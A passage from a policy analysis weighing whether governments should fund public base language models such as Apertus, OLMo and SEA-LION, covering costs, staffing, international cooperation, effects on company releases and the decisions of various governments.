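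Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, accepts that some public spending works like a financial option, but points out that options have prices and expiry dates. He wants small bets, each with a spending limit and a date on which the government renews or closes it. For a training team, that could mean reviewing every two years whether companies are still releasing base models, whether outside groups use the public one, and whether the gap between it and company models is growing.

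### Whether a model behind the frontier is useful

Many public models attract few users, as critics say. Even Tan and colleagues, who support public AI, describe "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". They blame slow bureaucracy, legal caution and a lack of people who know how to develop a product.

The Swiss experience is more encouraging. The Apertus team said in an interview with the Swiss software company ti&m that more than 100 scientific publications were based on the model. EPFL's announcement *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a translation service for confidential documents in the canton of Ticino and a newsroom in Basel that searches parliamentary transcripts. EPFL researchers have also used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models.

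This is weak evidence of how much outside demand there is. The publication count comes from the developers, who do not say how many of the publications only tested the model. The medical project comes from a university that helped build Apertus. Sanders and Schneier, who strongly support Apertus, compare its benchmark scores with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

How useful a public base model is depends on the kind of research. An older model with open data is good for tracing a behaviour to its source, but no use for studying a dangerous ability that has just appeared in closed models. Groups that adapt models to chemistry or medicine would use a public model mainly if companies stopped releasing open-weight ones. A public programme should therefore publish its data and checkpoints, which are valuable every year, and not judge itself mainly by its model's place in the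 rankings.

### Whether a public team can last

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complains that policy papers on the subject often contain ideas that are six months out of date, which is a long time in the industry where he works. Frontier companies also pay far more than universities do. In his notes on the American proposal *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood adds that a government cannot simply "invest" its staffing problems away.

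Ai2 is the best evidence that an organisation outside the big companies can keep a team, since it has released three generations of OLMo. The Swiss team built a 70-billion-parameter model with about 20 researchers working substantially on it for six months, according to Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders. These projects let researchers publish everything, which companies mostly do not. That freedom will attract some good researchers, but probably not enough to staff a frontier laboratory.

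Governments could also afford to pay a small team more. If the 30 people in the earlier estimate cost $1 million each instead of $300,000, the yearly total would rise from $14.5 million to $35.5 million. That is a large increase for a research council, but the total is still small compared with the $175 million that 10,000 GPUs would cost.

Dull work may be a bigger problem than pay. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for public use involves many tasks that do not lead to publications or tenure. A university that rewards only papers will lose the engineers who do this work, so it needs to give them permanent jobs separate from the academic track. In Switzerland, a new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, is meant to take on some of the work of providing the model to the public.

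A team can also survive but stop practising pretraining, the skill the government wanted to preserve. Singapore's national programme trained the first versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch. More recent versions are mostly fine-tuned from Google and Alibaba models. This was a reasonable way to get a better model for less money, but a team that only fine-tuned would have to learn pretraining again if companies stopped releasing open-weight models.

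### One country or several

Anyone can download a public model, so when one country pays for a model, most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Suppose the invented values of B = 40 and D = 300 cover researchers in ten similar countries. If one country pays the whole cost of 100 and counts only its tenth of the benefits, its break-even chance is (100 − 4)/30, or 320%, so training is never worth the cost. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays 10 and the break-even chance returns to 20%. But each country is still tempted to let the other nine pay.

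This is a better argument for cooperation than the usual one, which is scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other medium-sized powers could train frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computers, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them may be happy in their present jobs, so the figure is better evidence of where talent comes from than of who would join. Scale matters less for a model one generation behind, and Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, alone.

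Tan and colleagues doubt that Europe's research consortia can build competitive products while their members pursue 20 separate agendas. They propose a public-private company modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, starting with four laboratories. It would have a plan for closing down if it failed, and no permanent national quotas. They also mention ITER, the fusion project, and Galileo, the satellite navigation system, which were both delayed when governments disagreed or cut budgets. Leicht worries that the United States could persuade a member to leave a consortium by offering it a better deal, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably stay. *Features and Targets* proposes starting with national laboratories and linking them later, because that is simpler.

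To build a base model for research, one team with one machine should do the pretraining, and other countries should contribute money, text in their own languages and tests. BLOOM worked roughly like this, with hundreds of contributors and a single French supercomputer. Singapore plans to base a coming version of SEA-LION on Apertus, which would save it the cost of pretraining without making it depend on a company.

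### Effects on company releases

Public models might discourage companies from releasing theirs. Tan and colleagues warn that badly designed subsidies can crowd out private work, and that contracts reserved for a few providers can keep new ones out. Features and Targets predicts that good public models would instead push American companies to release more advanced ones. Neither view has direct evidence, because no public model has been strong enough to threaten a company's business.

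The companies' motives suggest that government models would displace few of their releases. Nvidia gains from free models whoever makes them, and cloud companies use free models to attract customers to their own servers. Start-ups that depend on attention have more to lose from a subsidised competitor. A government model one generation behind would take little attention away from them, but one at the frontier might take more. Training a government model would more clearly harm other scientists, who would lose supercomputer time.

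Critics also fear that governments would spend public money on spreading dangerous abilities. Like a company, a public developer cannot recall weights it has published. While companies publish stronger models, a weaker public one adds very little risk. After a halt, the risk depends on why releases stopped. If companies had closed their models to earn more, or China had stopped granting licences, a public model could replace the missing releases safely enough. But if governments had stopped releases because new models could help people build weapons, they could hardly publish an equally capable model of their own. The insurance would then cover only models below the danger level. A government should therefore leave such halts out of p, or count only part of the loss.

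### What governments have decided

| Government | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funded Ai2's open models in 2025, together with Nvidia | Scientific research, reproducibility, workforce skills |
| Switzerland | Released Apertus in 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in 2026 | Digital sovereignty, transparency, AI expertise, public services |
| European Union | Began funding OpenEuroLLM in 2025 | European languages |
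| Spain | Released ALIA, a family of public models, in 2025 | Spain's co-official languages |
| Singapore | Moved SEA-LION from its own pretraining to company weights | Southeast Asian languages, public services |

The American grant is the clearest case of a government paying to supply models for research. According to Jon Peddie Research, it is meant to produce models built specifically for American scientists and released with their weights and training data. By contrast, Uren reports that the two House committees that called for American open-weight models in November 2026 were mainly worried about American companies' dependence on cheap Chinese models, and had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor used them. A programme designed for those companies would aim for low prices and strong coding performance, and might not publish its training data.

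Switzerland has given several reasons for training its own model, Apertus. The grants of supercomputer time mention digital sovereignty as well as products for industry and public administration. Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Christoph concludes that the model belongs in the research budget or under standard-setting, because a country that gives its model to everyone gains no bargaining power from it.

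Language coverage is a good reason for governments to collect text and write tests, but a weaker reason to pretrain their own models. Singapore found it more practical to adapt company models, and Qwen already scores higher than most European models on tests of cultural knowledge. For languages that companies ignore, a public model may still be the only serious option.

Industrial policy is more prominent in Japan, where SoftBank, Sony and Honda support the National Foundation Model Initiative. Features and Targets also mentions plans for a sovereign open-source model in Germany and for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Llama 2. Such projects may help local companies, but researchers benefit only if the developers publish the weights.

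Governments do not list national prestige among their reasons for training base models, so it is hard to separate from sovereignty. One test is whether a government would be content to fund another country's fully open model. A government that only wants to supply researchers with models should be, so one that insists on a national model presumably also wants local industry, control or prestige. South Korea's competition excludes models built on other companies' weights, which makes little sense as a way to get researchers the best model.

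Large announcements are also a poor guide to what governments will spend. *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks* breaks down the €200 billion that the EU announced for AI investment. About €150 billion is a voluntary pledge by industry, and €20 billion is set aside for up to five very large computing centres. Only about €7 billion is committed public money, most of it relabelled from an existing supercomputing programme. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been telling governments since 2024 that every country must produce its own intelligence, and Nvidia sells most of the chips they would need to do so.
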